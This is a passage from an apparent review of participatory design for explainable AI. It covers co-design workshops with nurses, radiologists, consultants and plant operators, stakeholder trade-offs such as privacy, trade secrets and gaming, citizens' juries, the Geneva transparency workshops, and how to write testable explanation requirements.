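| How often is it wrong, and for whom? | Results on cases with known answers, broken down by group | Whether this particular answer is wrong |
| What would change the result? | Repeated runs with the changed input | Whether the same change would help the patient |
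| Why did it give this answer? | The model's own account, with a warning that it may not be faithful | What actually produced the answer |

Explanations that cite sources need the most careful wording. Many systems search a collection of documents and pass the relevant ones to the language model, but Ziems and colleagues point out that the model isn't guaranteed to use them. Other systems add citations after writing the answer. A physician can check the statement "This guideline supports the recommendation" by reading the guideline. "The recommendation is based on this guideline" also implies that the model used the guideline to reach its answer, which the citation doesn't show.

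A self-explanation can still be useful if people don't mistake it for a record of what happened inside the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating it as an argument that people can examine. For example, a medical system could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor, who can check each point against the patient's notes.

A team following the four steps would discover most of these limits in step 3, when engineers say which questions they can answer. Users whose questions can't be answered should learn this then, while they can still object to the choice of model or ask for better records, but the process doesn't include them in that meeting.

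## Joint design sessions with scripts, cards and sketches

A nurse and an engineer may find it hard to discuss AI explanations if the nurse doesn't know what the engineer could build and the engineer doesn't know what a night shift is like. Researchers have therefore given participants something to work on together, such as a script to correct, cards to choose from or paper to draw on.

### A script from designer to user

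Ferreira and Monteiro argue for early discussion partly because users need designers and developers to help them with the hard task of imagining how a system will fit into their work and affect their decisions. Most frameworks for choosing explanations assumed that the user was a data scientist or developer. Guides from Google and IBM also covered other users, but they listed points to consider and left teams to work out how to run the discussion.

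Ferreira and Monteiro used semiotic engineering, a theory that treats an interface as a message from designer to user, to structure the discussion. The designer isn't there when a nurse opens a screen, so the nurse has to work out from the screen what it is for and how to use it. The SigniFYIng Message is a template in which the designer writes this message in plain sentences. Researchers had usually used it to inspect existing software.

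Ferreira and Monteiro tried the template on MarIANA, a chatbot that health professionals in Brazil had helped design. It supports people who care at home for older adults with high blood pressure. In the scenario, a nurse on a night shift receives the message "I am 80% confident that you need to contact João's caregiver." The message also describes João's blood pressure as "exponentially high". The nurse has to decide whether to call immediately and what to advise.

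MarIANA's designer filled in the template for this nurse. The answers in the table are shortened.

| Part | Words of the template | What the designer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "Here is my understanding of who you are" | A nurse who helps more than 20 home-care patients with high blood pressure and works shifts at a regional hospital |
| What | "what I've learned you want or need to do" | Assess each emergency notification quickly, sometimes in the middle of other tasks, and decide about a patient who is somewhere else |
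| Why | "in which preferred ways, and why" | Understand the notification in more detail, from past blood pressure, notes on the last home visit, current medicines and the features that caused it |
| How | "This is the system that I have therefore designed for you" | A monitoring dashboard with explanations |
| When and where | "This is the way you can or should use it" | After a notification, read a summary with a possible cause and the evidence, open further details such as the caregiver's conversations with MarIANA, and give feedback on the explanation |

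The designer then discussed the message with an "end-user's advocate", who spoke for the nurses because the Covid-19 pandemic kept the researchers from reaching any. The designer felt that the exercise had made him think more broadly about how the alert would affect a nurse's decision, and he changed his earlier design into a prototype dashboard that shows the evidence behind the one-line alert. Ferreira and Monteiro don't describe the earlier design, so it is hard to tell how much the template contributed.

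The completed template does not explain the 80%. A nurse tired of false alarms might have asked whether four out of five similar alerts had led to a necessary call.

The script would probably work better with a real nurse than with a stand-in. A line such as "Here is my understanding of who you are" is easy to contradict, and a nurse is more likely to know what to correct. She might reply that at night she also looks after a full ward and can't get to a computer, in which case a dashboard is the wrong design.

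Each message is also written for only one kind of user. The nurse's dashboard shows evidence from the caregiver's conversations with the chatbot, and the caregiver might want to know that before confiding in the chatbot. A designer who wrote a separate message to the caregiver would have to mention this.

Ferreira and Monteiro planned to continue with healthcare workers, but no such study seems to have followed. *Investigating the Extended Metacommunication Template* describes a longer version of the script, with questions about analysis, design, implementation and evaluation. Developers working on speculative designs tried that version. Heerlien's *Design Guidelines for XAI in the Healthcare Domain* comes closer to the original plan, with a project on explanations for home care and physiotherapy that set out to include users throughout.

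### Cards for building an explanation

With the AI-DEC, a card deck, users design the explanations themselves. The deck has four types of card, and each type includes a "Design your own!" card for ideas the other cards don't cover.

| Card type | What the user decides | Options in the deck |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What the explanation contains | System metrics, endorsement by experts or peers, counterfactuals, causes, a breakdown into parts, comparisons, examples |
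| Modality | How it presents the content | Metaphors, badges, lists, summaries, everyday language, icons and pictures, diagrams and graphs |
| Frequency | When it appears | Once at a chosen moment, gradually, on demand |
| Direction | Who can respond | Nobody (one-way), the user (two-way), several people (multi-way) |

In *The AI-DEC*, 16 people in the United States who used AI systems at work tried the cards. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five had jobs the researchers grouped as management. Each met one-on-one with a researcher for about an hour. Participants first used Liao and colleagues' question bank to choose the five question categories that mattered most to them. They then built their explanations from as many cards as they liked and described how these explanations would fit into their work.

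One radiologist designed two explanations of the same result, one for experts and one for trainees. Experts would get a short list of alternative diagnoses, with rankings and metrics, only if they asked for it. Trainees would get causes and examples after every result, in words and diagrams, and could ask questions. A banker new to the job wanted to see what senior colleagues had decided in similar cases, because repeatedly asking the manager was uncomfortable.

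A loan officer chose counterfactuals to find out whether changing an application would allow a larger loan. This is a safer use of "what if?" than the Zurich physician's question about mannitol, because the lending system decides the loan and changing the input can change what the customer gets.

In many of the designs, participants asked for control as much as for explanation. The doctors wanted to correct the system's errors and see a list of what had changed as a result. The management group included two crew members at restaurant or retail chains whose shifts the system scheduled, and one of them wanted it to ask for help when it was uncertain. If the system is to learn from corrections, somebody has to store them, check them and retrain the model. The team should therefore find out early that users want this, because a "two-way" card makes it look like just a feature of the screen.

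Thirteen of the 16 participants said the cards helped them turn vague preferences into a design. The researcher interviewing them had helped to create the deck, which may have made their answers more favourable. The study also did not compare the cards with a plain interview. Four participants thought the cards would be harder to use for an unfamiliar AI system, which is a serious drawback for a method meant for the start of a project. Three of the four suggested first giving people a short summary of the system's abilities and limits, which would be easy to do.

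No developer of the participants' systems took part, and nobody built the explanations. Participants could therefore choose any card without giving anything up, which invites the why-not mentality. An engineer in the sessions could have said which cards were expensive or impossible to build. Five participants wanted to use the deck with designers and engineers in this way, and one doctor called it a possible "middleman" between them.

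### Paper prototypes in Estonia

Drawing a screen forces people to be more specific. For *Explaining It Your Way* (2024), Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues spent a day with five consultants from Estonia's unemployment insurance fund. The consultants already worked with OTT, a tool the fund had used since 2020. It estimates how likely an unemployed person is to find a job within 180 days and lists the factors that raise or lower the estimate.

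The consultants worked in two small groups, with five researchers to lead, take notes and translate. They invented a typical colleague, mapped her working day and marked where things went wrong. Both groups chose the same problem: they didn't know how to interpret OTT's output. Each group then drew a solution, showed it to the other and revised it.

One consultant wouldn't use the predictions in a meeting, because being unable to give the reasons "won't make a good impression on my client." In both drawings, clicking on a factor opens a pop-up window with a written explanation and suggestions for helping the client. Each group independently chose text because the software already showed them plenty of graphics, and text was quicker to read and easier to copy into the client's action plan, which they wanted to do with a single click.

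The consultants also wrote sample explanations. One, for a client in a rural area without a driving licence, gave the statistical link between having no licence and a lower chance of finding work. In another version, they wrote that the chance was lower because fewer workplaces were within the client's reach.

A method that explains OTT's model could at most supply the statistical link, although the link and the reason look equally easy to produce on paper. The reason comes from the consultants' knowledge of rural life. Someone would have to write such reasons by hand and check that they apply to the client, since even a rural client might live next door to a large employer. OTT's developers weren't there to point this out, and Weitz and colleagues recommend contacting the developers before a workshop of this kind.

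No jobseekers took part either, although the one-click copy would send them the explanations in the updated action plan they receive from consultants after each meeting. One of the sample texts puts a 19-year-old "in the red zone because of age and no working experience". The client might find this insulting, even if it might be useful to a colleague. Weitz and colleagues suggest including clients in future.

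Even daily users found the task difficult. One said, "I know what I want to see there", but struggled to give an example. The researchers supplied keywords such as fairness and control, which got people talking but may also have influenced what they said.

At the end of the workshop, one consultant expected to use OTT more. The workshop had partly served as training, so some of its benefit might have come from teaching participants about the tool. More use is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable enough to justify it, and the workshop didn't examine that. It produced two paper prototypes, and nobody had yet built or tested the new screens.

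### Sketches with radiologists and developers

For *CHERIE*, Fouad, Hakobyan and colleagues held a workshop on chest X-rays in March 2024 with a better mix of people. About a third of the 30 participants came from healthcare and the rest from fields such as AI and interface design. Each of the four groups combined medical and technical expertise. Participants reviewed a prototype that diagnosed X-rays and highlighted the regions that had influenced the result, then sketched improvements with pens and sticky notes.

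Participants strongly preferred to see the original X-ray before the AI's diagnosis, so that the diagnosis would not bias their reading. A radiologist asked what needs explaining might not think to mention this order. Because radiologists work in dark rooms, they wanted a dark display. They also wanted to fade the highlighting in and out over the X-ray, because an explanation that covers part of the image can hide what they need to check.

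Some participants asked for 3D views. An ordinary chest X-ray is flat, so the depth would have to come from another scan or an estimate, and a sketch doesn't show which. Estimated depth could make the picture more convincing without adding any evidence.

The groups also concluded that patients need simpler explanations, but Fouad and colleagues list no patients among the participants. The workshop produced handwritten notes, sketches and a set of recommendations. The researchers planned to add the suggested features and then put the system into clinical use, so they had not yet tested whether showing the X-ray first reduces bias with this tool.

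### Letting plant operators throw ideas away

Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, tested a design on people who hadn't helped to make it. They worked with operators at a plant that turns wood into paper pulp, who try to keep the level of lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together, steady. An AI model forecasts that level. An earlier interface that let operators give feedback to the AI had failed.

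The designers first interviewed five operators. They then held three sessions, each with two operators and two designers. After showing how the system would explain its forecasts, the designers asked how the operators would like to "communicate back". They waited until then to bring out printed sketches for the operators to alter, add to or discard.

The operators had doubts about a screen for rating the AI's predictions. "This type of feedback is only useful for the AI," one said. They also disliked a competitive points table, because they were all working towards the same goal. The designers had included the table because other research suggested that game-like features encourage people to use new technology.

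The favourite idea took shape during the first session. Operators would drag a planned action, such as a change in cooking conditions, onto the forecast graph and see the forecast update. They could also add a factor the model had no data on, such as damp wood chips. The same gesture would give the AI information and help the operator plan.

Three other operators then each tried a clickable mock-up from their control room for about 45 minutes. They were generally positive, and one remarked that "today we guess a lot", but they were sceptical about collecting points.

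A mock-up can show that operators want such a graph and can use it, but not that its answers would be right. A model built on past data may get the effect of an adjustment wrong, because operators often make one when the process is already going wrong. The forecast also covers only 90 minutes, while an adjustment typically takes several hours to have its effect, so the graph might end before the effect appears. Someone has to settle both problems with the people who build the model before promising operators a planning tool.

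Hashmati and colleagues acknowledge that their ready-made sketches may have influenced the operators, and recommend holding a separate session to generate ideas first. But starting with sketches rather than a blank page had the advantage of giving people something to reject.

### Testing the interface before the robot works alone

PAL Robotics reversed the usual order of development in a project with a geriatric unit. In *Co-designing Explainable Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues propose that engineers develop a robot's autonomous behaviour only after users find its interface understandable. Until then, a person can control the robot remotely.

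The team did this on the ward for four hours a day over seven days, covering the morning, afternoon and night shifts. Staff tried the robot for deliveries, video calls, looking into rooms and patrolling for hazards. Deliveries had sounded useful, but most patients couldn't reach the robot to take anything from it. Staff also found that giving it a destination and waiting for it took longer than carrying the item themselves.

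After acting out situations in a workshop, the staff and researchers chose patrolling, in which the robot would watch for fallen patients and send an alarm to a nurse's phone. The researchers then listed 37 situations in a table that nursing staff might not understand. They scored each situation from 0 to 5 for how often it was likely to happen and for how poorly staff would understand it. They used the average of the two scores to decide which situations to test first.

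In one of the situations, the robot raises an alarm for a fall, but the person is sitting in a chair. It scored 3 on both scales. The researchers planned three kinds of help:

- **Before use:** training and written information about what the robot can and cannot detect.
- **During the alarm:** an insistent sound, then the robot's picture with the relevant area marked, the reason for the alarm and a colour for the level of confidence.
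- **On request:** nothing more, because they thought a nurse wouldn't need it.

Staff of different ages and seniority tested the alarms while engineers still controlled the robot. The picture helped them decide whether to act on the alarm or dismiss it. They asked for the location in the phone notification, flashing lights on the robot and a different sound for each kind of alarm, so they could tell what had happened without unlocking the phone. After further changes, they approved the design.

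If the team designs the alarm first, engineers know what the detection software has to produce. A model that reports only "fall" or "no fall" can't mark the relevant area of a picture, so the nurses' wishes could affect the choice of model. The scoring needs more care. A rare situation that completely baffles staff scores 1 for frequency and 5 for confusion, which averages 3, the same as the chair. Gebellí and colleagues also allow teams to use the higher score, here 5. Neither formula counts harm to the patient, so a missed fall could score low because no alarm goes off to confuse staff.

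The project tested an interface on a real ward, with people doing the robot's thinking. Staff could understand the staged alarms, but the autonomous robot might make mistakes that nobody thought to stage. Managers wanted records for tracing incidents, while nurses cared more about better performance. The table had no entries for patients.

### One alert, four ways to discuss it

The table illustrates how these formats differ by showing how a nurse might discuss João's home-care alert in each one. The comparison is a judgement based on the cases above, since none of the studies compared the formats on the same system.

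| Format | What the nurse could easily point out | What everyone might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The designer has misunderstood her shift or who is allowed to call the caregiver | Whether the screen is readable |
| Cards | She wants a short summary first, and a doctor should be able to reply | Whether the system can supply what she chose |
| Sketch | João's latest readings should come before the "80% confident" | Whether the data for each part of the screen exist |
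| Trial on a shift | She can't open the dashboard while giving out medicines | Failures that the team didn't stage |

It is probably best to start with a script, because it needs only a page of text and a wrong assumption about the nurse's job would spoil everything drawn later. Cards are more useful when people can't think of alternatives to the explanation they already know. Sketches are useful when people disagree about order and detail. A trial takes the most time (28 hours on the ward in the robot project), but it was the only format in which staff found that an idea they liked wasn't worth having.

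The doctors, bankers, consultants, radiologists and plant operators all worked on systems that already existed in some form, so their sessions are better evidence about how to improve a screen than about how to choose a model. For such sessions to influence the choice of model, a developer would have to join them early and write beside each part of a sketch where its information would come from, whether the model, the patient's record or a nurse's own knowledge. If a part has no source, the team has a reason to reconsider the model or the data while it can still change them.

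## Settling conflicts between stakeholders

Joint sessions often bring out competing wishes, like those of the managers and nurses in the hospital robot project. Explanations also compete with other aims. A review by Chazette and colleagues, cited by Deters and colleagues, found that explanations can harm a system's performance and security and make it more expensive to develop. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) summarises work by Köhl and colleagues, who argue that teams should treat requirements for explanations as explicit trade-offs.

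A team can resolve many of these conflicts by showing different people different things. That doesn't work when the conflict is over something they all share, such as the model itself.

### What people disagree about

The most familiar conflict is between detail and reading time. The legal experts in the study by State and colleagues wanted more information in explanations they already found hard to understand. One suggested layered explanations with a "for more info, click here" option. A hospital alert could start with one line and let the physician open the rest. The team would still have to decide what to put in that line, and physicians may read nothing else during a busy shift.

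Openness can also conflict with privacy. An alert might explain a patient's risk by describing the most similar past patients. Physicians may find this useful, but a reader might recognise a past patient who had a rare disease. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) identifies 57 articles from 2019 to 2024 on the conflict between privacy and explanation. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and concludes that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. The risk depends partly on what the system reveals, how an attacker gets it and what the attacker already knows, so each team has to assess its own case.

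The hospital could show the full descriptions only to staff who are already allowed to read those patients' records. This wouldn't help a patient with a rare disease who wants their own result explained. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) warns that explanations based on examples are more likely to reveal minority groups' data than other people's, and that protecting the data may leave these groups with poorer explanations.

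Companies often refuse to explain a system because competitors could copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that trade secrecy justifies withholding much less than companies claim. If Amazon had a perfect model for finding the best engineers, it wouldn't want Google to see how the model worked, but it could safely disclose where the model's data came from. Likewise, a supplier could tell an emergency physician what kinds of patients its model was validated on without revealing the model's weights. When a public hospital commissions a custom system, the price already covers development, so the supplier doesn't need secrecy to recover its costs.

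People may also use an explanation to get a result they don't deserve, which researchers call gaming the system. New York City school officials gave this as one reason for not telling parents how the city's admissions lottery works. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold:

- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure.
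- People can change the characteristic in question.
- The change costs them little enough to be worthwhile.
- It improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

Suppose a bank's model favours applicants with a high account balance on the day they apply. An applicant who borrows money from a relative for a week meets all four conditions, but one who pays off a debt doesn't, because they really have become a better risk. The bank could therefore tell applicants how debts affect the score and show the rule about balances only to an auditor, unless the law entitles applicants to more. Replacing that rule would be even better.

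Secrecy isn't a reliable defence, though. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, found that people tended to underestimate the most important factor in a model and overestimate the least important one, even when they had an explanation of the weights. In their mathematical analysis, such mistakes sometimes hurt the company too, because qualified applicants did too little and were rejected, while unqualified ones did more than they needed to and were accepted. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) looks for a way for a company to disclose only part of the model without misleading people into actions that harm them.

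Finally, providing one group's explanation can make it harder to provide another's. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system that screens about 4.2 million payments a day and blocks suspicious ones. Compliance officers need a log that reveals tampering so they can reconstruct a decision later. Fraud analysts need to see which features mattered so they can quickly overrule a mistake. Even with separate screens, both groups' explanations would share the 200 milliseconds the system has to prepare the data, score the payment and explain the result. One solution might be to log the inputs and the model version immediately and compute the analyst's explanation only when an analyst opens the case.

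A team can discover many of these limits by asking about them at the start. The checklist in *How to choose an Explainability Method* (Vermeire et al., 2021) includes how long people have to read an explanation, how large it can be, which inputs the system may not show and whether it may show other people's data. The table gives a rough judgement of which conflicts separate explanations can solve.

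| Conflict | Do separate explanations solve it? | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Detail or reading time | Mostly, with a short version first and more on request | What everyone sees first |
| Openness or privacy | Partly, if only authorised staff see other patients' details | How much to tell people with rare conditions |
| Openness or trade secrets | Often, if an auditor or court sees the protected parts | What the public can see |
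| Openness or gaming | Often, if the public sees what nobody can game | How much honest applicants can learn |
| One group or another | Yes, if the same model and records can supply both | The model, the data and any shared time limit |

Separate explanations have drawbacks of their own. Winikoff and colleagues point to interviews in which people took on the viewpoints of other roles. A nurse, for example, may want to see the patient's version before talking to the patient. The versions can also seem to contradict each other, as when XstrAI listed risk factors in a different order for patients and clinicians.

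### When everyone has to share one model

A hospital normally uses one model for all its patients. If the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain, the hospital can't satisfy both the people who want accuracy and the people who want an explanation.

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry faced this choice in a study by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Each jury had 18 members, selected to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the issues. For each of four uses, the jurors voted anonymously for one of three systems. The table shows the two juries' combined votes.

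| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the healthcare cases, jurors thought an accurate decision would save lives or prevent the waste of a kidney. They gave more weight to explanations in recruitment and criminal justice, where an explanation could help a person do better in future or expose a biased decision.

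The result differs sharply from that of a survey by Diprose and colleagues, in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. But that survey didn't ask them to give up any accuracy in exchange for explanations.

The juries' choice was somewhat artificial because the organisers set the accuracy levels to make the options clearly different. In practice, a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. On healthcare, jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney. On recruitment, they heard from agency staff who would use the system. A rejected applicant might have given them a different view.

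### Six workshops in Geneva

Geneva University Hospitals tried to reach agreement on a much longer list of demands. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes six one-hour workshops there, which moved from open questions to votes on specific measures. The paper uses "transparency" to include audits and a person's right to have a human review an automated decision, as well as explanations.

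The organisers selected 31 of 44 applicants. Four people joined from the fourth workshop on, to keep the panel diverse after others dropped out. Between 20 and 29 people attended each session. The panel consisted of 11 health professionals, 11 other staff (mostly software developers and administrators), three medical students, four patients, a carer and a parent.

The first workshop began without definitions or a technical introduction, so that the organisers' ideas wouldn't steer the answers. Participants responded to seven open prompts on sticky notes and then discussed them. The researchers sorted 275 comments into ten themes. In the opening questionnaire, 13 of 29 people had never heard of AI transparency, yet 25 rated it important or very important, which may be another example of the why-not mentality.

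For the second workshop, the researchers collected possible measures from a Swiss e-government standard, the AI Act and a transparency index from Stanford University. Participants sorted the measures into essential, useful and accessory. They followed the rule "the impossible does not exist", which meant ignoring whether the hospital could provide a measure. The final list had eighteen measures.

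*A Zoo of AI Transparency Indicators* (Bjelogrlic et al., 2026) reports ratings from 25 people. Human review of automated decisions came first, with 21 people (84%) rating it essential and nobody rating it accessory. Three measures tied for second at 68%: explaining the main factors behind a result, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence. Only one person considered information about environmental impact essential.

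The top choice was therefore not an explanation. An explanation can help a patient decide whether to ask for a review, but the hospital still has to provide a reviewer.

In the third workshop, participants considered five uses of AI, each closer to deciding a patient's treatment than the last. For every measure and use, they rated the risk on a scale of 1 to 5 and, on a scale of 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need to accept the use. In the fourth workshop, they heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits, then repeated the ratings. The table shows the average minimum transparency after the briefing.

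| Use | Example | Average minimum (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Informing patients | A public chatbot about symptoms | 6.54 |
| Informing clinicians | A tool that summarises documents around a visit | 7.18 |
| Triage | Deciding whom to see first | 7.44 |
| Diagnosis | Proposing a diagnosis from clinical data | 7.68 |
| Treatment | Recommending a treatment | 7.71 |

Average demands rose with the depth of AI's involvement, but the last increase was tiny, and ratings of a single measure typically varied by two to four points. Participants thought triage was the riskiest use, although they demanded more transparency for diagnosis and treatment. The demand for human review, however, was highest for triage, at 9.0, and fell to 8.2 for treatment. A hospital that relied only on the averages might assign its reviewers to the wrong uses.

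The briefing hardly changed the ratings. The average for each use moved by at most 0.25 points, and learning about explanation methods didn't relieve participants' concerns. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that technical education is no substitute for building transparency into a system. That seems sensible, but they tested only one short briefing and had no comparison group that gave the ratings twice without it.

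In the fifth workshop, lawyers answered questions on subjects including liability, consent, medical secrecy and trade secrets. Their answers influenced some of the proposals in the final workshop, such as notices about data handling and stronger external audits. A session like this is worthwhile because legal duties apply whatever a panel decides.

### What the panel accepted and rejected

For the sixth workshop, the researchers drafted concrete solutions, and participants split into eight mixed subgroups to judge them. Each subgroup discussed a solution and gave it one agreed score: 0 for unacceptable, 1 for needing rework or 2 for satisfactory. The researchers then averaged the scores and applied these rules:

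| Average score | Verdict | Number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more, with strong agreement | Accepted as it stood | 79 |
| 1.5 or more, with scores spread out | For discussion | 44 |
| At least 1 but below 1.5 | For rework | 26 |
| Below 1 | Rejected | 2 |

Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe one of the two rejected solutions, which was to record in the prescription or care plan that AI was involved, but they don't give the panel's reasons for rejecting it. Those reasons would have been useful, because an accident investigator might need such a record. Solutions for keeping audit logs scored 1.88 on average, so the panel may have objected only to where the record would appear.

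Another solution, a right to contact a person, lost support in the highest-stakes uses because participants doubted that it was feasible. In the earlier ranking, where the rules excluded feasibility, 56% had called access to a human contact essential. Ignoring feasibility at first probably encouraged people to express wishes they would otherwise have kept to themselves, but it also meant that a serious practical doubt emerged only four workshops later, when there was little time left to work on it.

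The ranking also depended on what was on the list. The list omitted data confidentiality and patient consent, which the researchers added in the final workshop because participants kept raising them. As a result, the panel never ranked privacy against explanations, although the two can conflict. The researchers drafted no solutions for environmental impact, which had ranked last, so the person who considered it essential had no solutions on that issue to vote on.

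Bjelogrlic and colleagues acknowledge that the participants, all volunteers, were probably curious about AI. Everyone who answered the opening questionnaire had already used AI privately. People who avoid AI might have set higher minimums or refused some uses altogether. The results also come from a single hospital under Swiss law. Bjelogrlic and colleagues recommend reusing the protocol but not the numbers, though they have not yet run the protocol at other hospitals.

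### How a consensus vote can hide an objection

A single score from each mixed subgroup can hide who disagreed. Suppose 24 people consider a proposal to print an AI risk score in every discharge letter. The 18 staff and students would rate it 2 (satisfactory). The six patients and carers would rate it 0 because relatives often read these letters.

The organisers divide everyone into eight subgroups of three. Six subgroups contain one patient or carer each, and two contain none. If every subgroup settles on the view of its majority, all eight report a 2. Under the Geneva rules, the verdict depends entirely on whose scores the organisers count:

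| Scores counted | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of the eight subgroups | 2.0 | Accepted unanimously |
| One from each of the 24 people | 1.5 | For discussion |
| One from each of the six patients and carers | 0 | Rejected |

Real subgroups don't always follow the majority. A patient might persuade two doctors who had never thought about relatives, which is a good reason to mix the groups. But nobody could tell from the final scores whether the patients had persuaded the others, changed their own minds or given up. In Geneva, 14 solutions received unanimous scores, and we can't rule out a similar objection to any of them from the scores alone.

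Time pressure makes it easier to give up. If each Geneva subgroup scored all 151 solutions within the hour, it had less than half a minute for each.

A simple remedy is for everyone to vote privately before and after the discussion and to write a few words beside any 0. The organisers can then report the votes by role. In a small panel this may reveal how the only parent voted, so the organisers might have to combine some roles. Private voting also takes longer, so it would be sensible to put fewer solutions to the vote.

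### Choosing a method and a decision-maker

Ranking is useful at the start, when a team has to decide which items on a long list to examine first. It doesn't show what people would give up, because participants can call almost everything essential. It also works poorly if the team drops something that a few people badly need because it ranked low.

Setting a minimum is more useful when the number has a clear meaning. A developer can't do much with a demand that human review score 8.2 out of 10. If patients want a person to review a decision within one day and the hospital needs three days, both sides know how far apart they are and can discuss extra staff or a faster process for urgent cases.

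Consensus works well for wording, order and layout, because people can keep changing a proposal until nobody objects strongly. It works less well for choosing between two models when no compromise is possible. The juries' method is better for that, because jurors saw each option's disadvantages and voted privately. But voting doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. In the criminal justice case, the votes split 15, 13 and 8, so no system had a majority.

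The Geneva protocol doesn't specify who should settle the 44 solutions left for discussion, but the law does specify who settles some disputes. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an authority or court settles disputes over trade secrets. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, adds that the same applies when a company says an explanation would reveal other people's protected data. National law can't set a general rule denying access merely because a trade secret is at stake.

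Most disagreements about a screen or a model will never reach a court, and the organisation that uses the system will usually make the final decision because it has to pay for the system and answer for its use. These responsibilities also make it a party to the dispute, often with more power than the others.

Cofone and Strandburg propose a way to limit an organisation's discretion over what it keeps secret. The organisation would first publish its system's error rates and results for different groups, which reveal no trade secrets and don't help anyone game the system. If these figures showed large disparities, the organisation would have to justify them or disclose more. An independent auditor or government agency could examine details that the public can't see. Cofone and Strandburg warn that these intermediaries have their own interests, so it matters who pays the auditor.

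For everyday design disputes, a team should name the decision-maker before the first vote and require written reasons for overruling an objection. The decision-maker also needs to know why people object. In the invented vote on discharge letters, the average of 1.5 shows only that people disagreed. If the decision-maker knows that patients worry about relatives reading the letter, the hospital could leave the score out and give it to patients who ask.

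## Writing explanation requirements that can be built and tested

Suppose everyone at a workshop agrees that nurses should see the main reason for an alert. The nurse who asked for this expects a blood pressure reading she can check, while the data scientist expects the input with the largest Shapley value. Three months later, a developer who wasn't there finds "show main reason" in the minutes and has to decide what it means. The developer can follow the agreement and still build something other than what the nurse may have thought she had agreed to.

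Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, describe a problem that often occurs in software projects, where people use the same word for different things without noticing. "Usability" can mean long-term efficiency to one developer and simplicity to another. *On Evidence-based Risk Management in Requirements Engineering* (2017) gives results from a survey of practitioners in various fields, in which 48% reported problems with incomplete or hidden requirements and 33% with requirements that were too abstract.

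*Measuring the Fitness-for-Purpose of Requirements* (2024) describes an approach that judges a requirement by how well it supports the work that depends on it. For an explanation requirement, that work is mostly building and testing. The wording should be precise enough for a developer to build the explanation without guessing what the workshop meant, and for a tester to show when the explanation has failed.

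### The form of an explanation requirement

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) proposed the template that is usually the starting point: a system must be explainable to a target group, in a context, with respect to a stated matter.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) uses a car's navigation system to show why these parts matter. The planned route leaves the motorway and rejoins it at the next junction because the system has received a message about an accident. The message log contains the reason, but only an engineer could understand it. A symbol on the map would be enough for most drivers. A spoken explanation would be useless to a deaf driver, and a complicated explanation might fail if the driver had only a few seconds to take it in.

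By their definition, something is an explanation for a group only if it makes any representative member understand the matter. The team therefore has to decide who is representative. On a night shift, that could be a nurse who has worked on the ward for ten years or an agency nurse on her first night.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compare four versions of the definition in *In Terms of Explainability*. They prefer to say that an explanation "contributes to" understanding, since explaining often takes several exchanges. This wording is more realistic but easier to satisfy, because almost any true sentence contributes something. They add that the contribution should be measurable and that the explanation should follow from provably correct models of the system. Engineers might be able to prove a model correct if they wrote the system's rules themselves. For a neural network with a post-hoc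 explanation, a team will usually have to test the explanation's faithfulness on examples.

Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, add a pass mark that the stakeholder chooses. In their example, a robot and a nurse race for the same medical kit, and the system explains what affects the nurse's chances. The nurse rates a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5, and the system passes if the average rating is above, say, 4.

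That requirement is an improvement because a tester can show that a system doesn't meet it. But a high rating may only mean that the nurse liked the explanation. Bohlender and Köhl distinguish real understanding from the feeling of having understood. They also warn against judging understanding only by its effects, since an engineer who receives a ready-made fix can repair a bug without understanding it. Similarly, a screen that displays "Call the caregiver" may get a nurse to call without telling her why.

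Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues (2023), in *Transparency and explainability of AI systems*, studied the AI ethics guidelines of 16 organisations and proposed a fill-in sentence for writing requirements, which they then tried with practitioners. The sentence has blanks for who wants the explanation, of what aspect, of which system, from whom and in what situation. In one example from an earlier version of the paper, published under the same title, a user asks for an understandable explanation of the system's behaviour while using it, which includes nothing a tester could check. *Candidate solutions for defining explainability requirements* (2024), a literature study, concluded that most proposals had not been evaluated in real projects, so others may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

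To make the form usable, a team can add five things: what triggers the explanation, what it contains, what it looks like, how quickly it must work, and a test for accepting it.

### Rewriting one requirement

This invented example has a setting similar to that of MarIANA, the home-care chatbot. A caregiver sends in a patient's blood pressure readings, and a model alerts a night-shift hospital nurse when it predicts that the patient needs a call.

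| Draft | What is still open |
|---|---|
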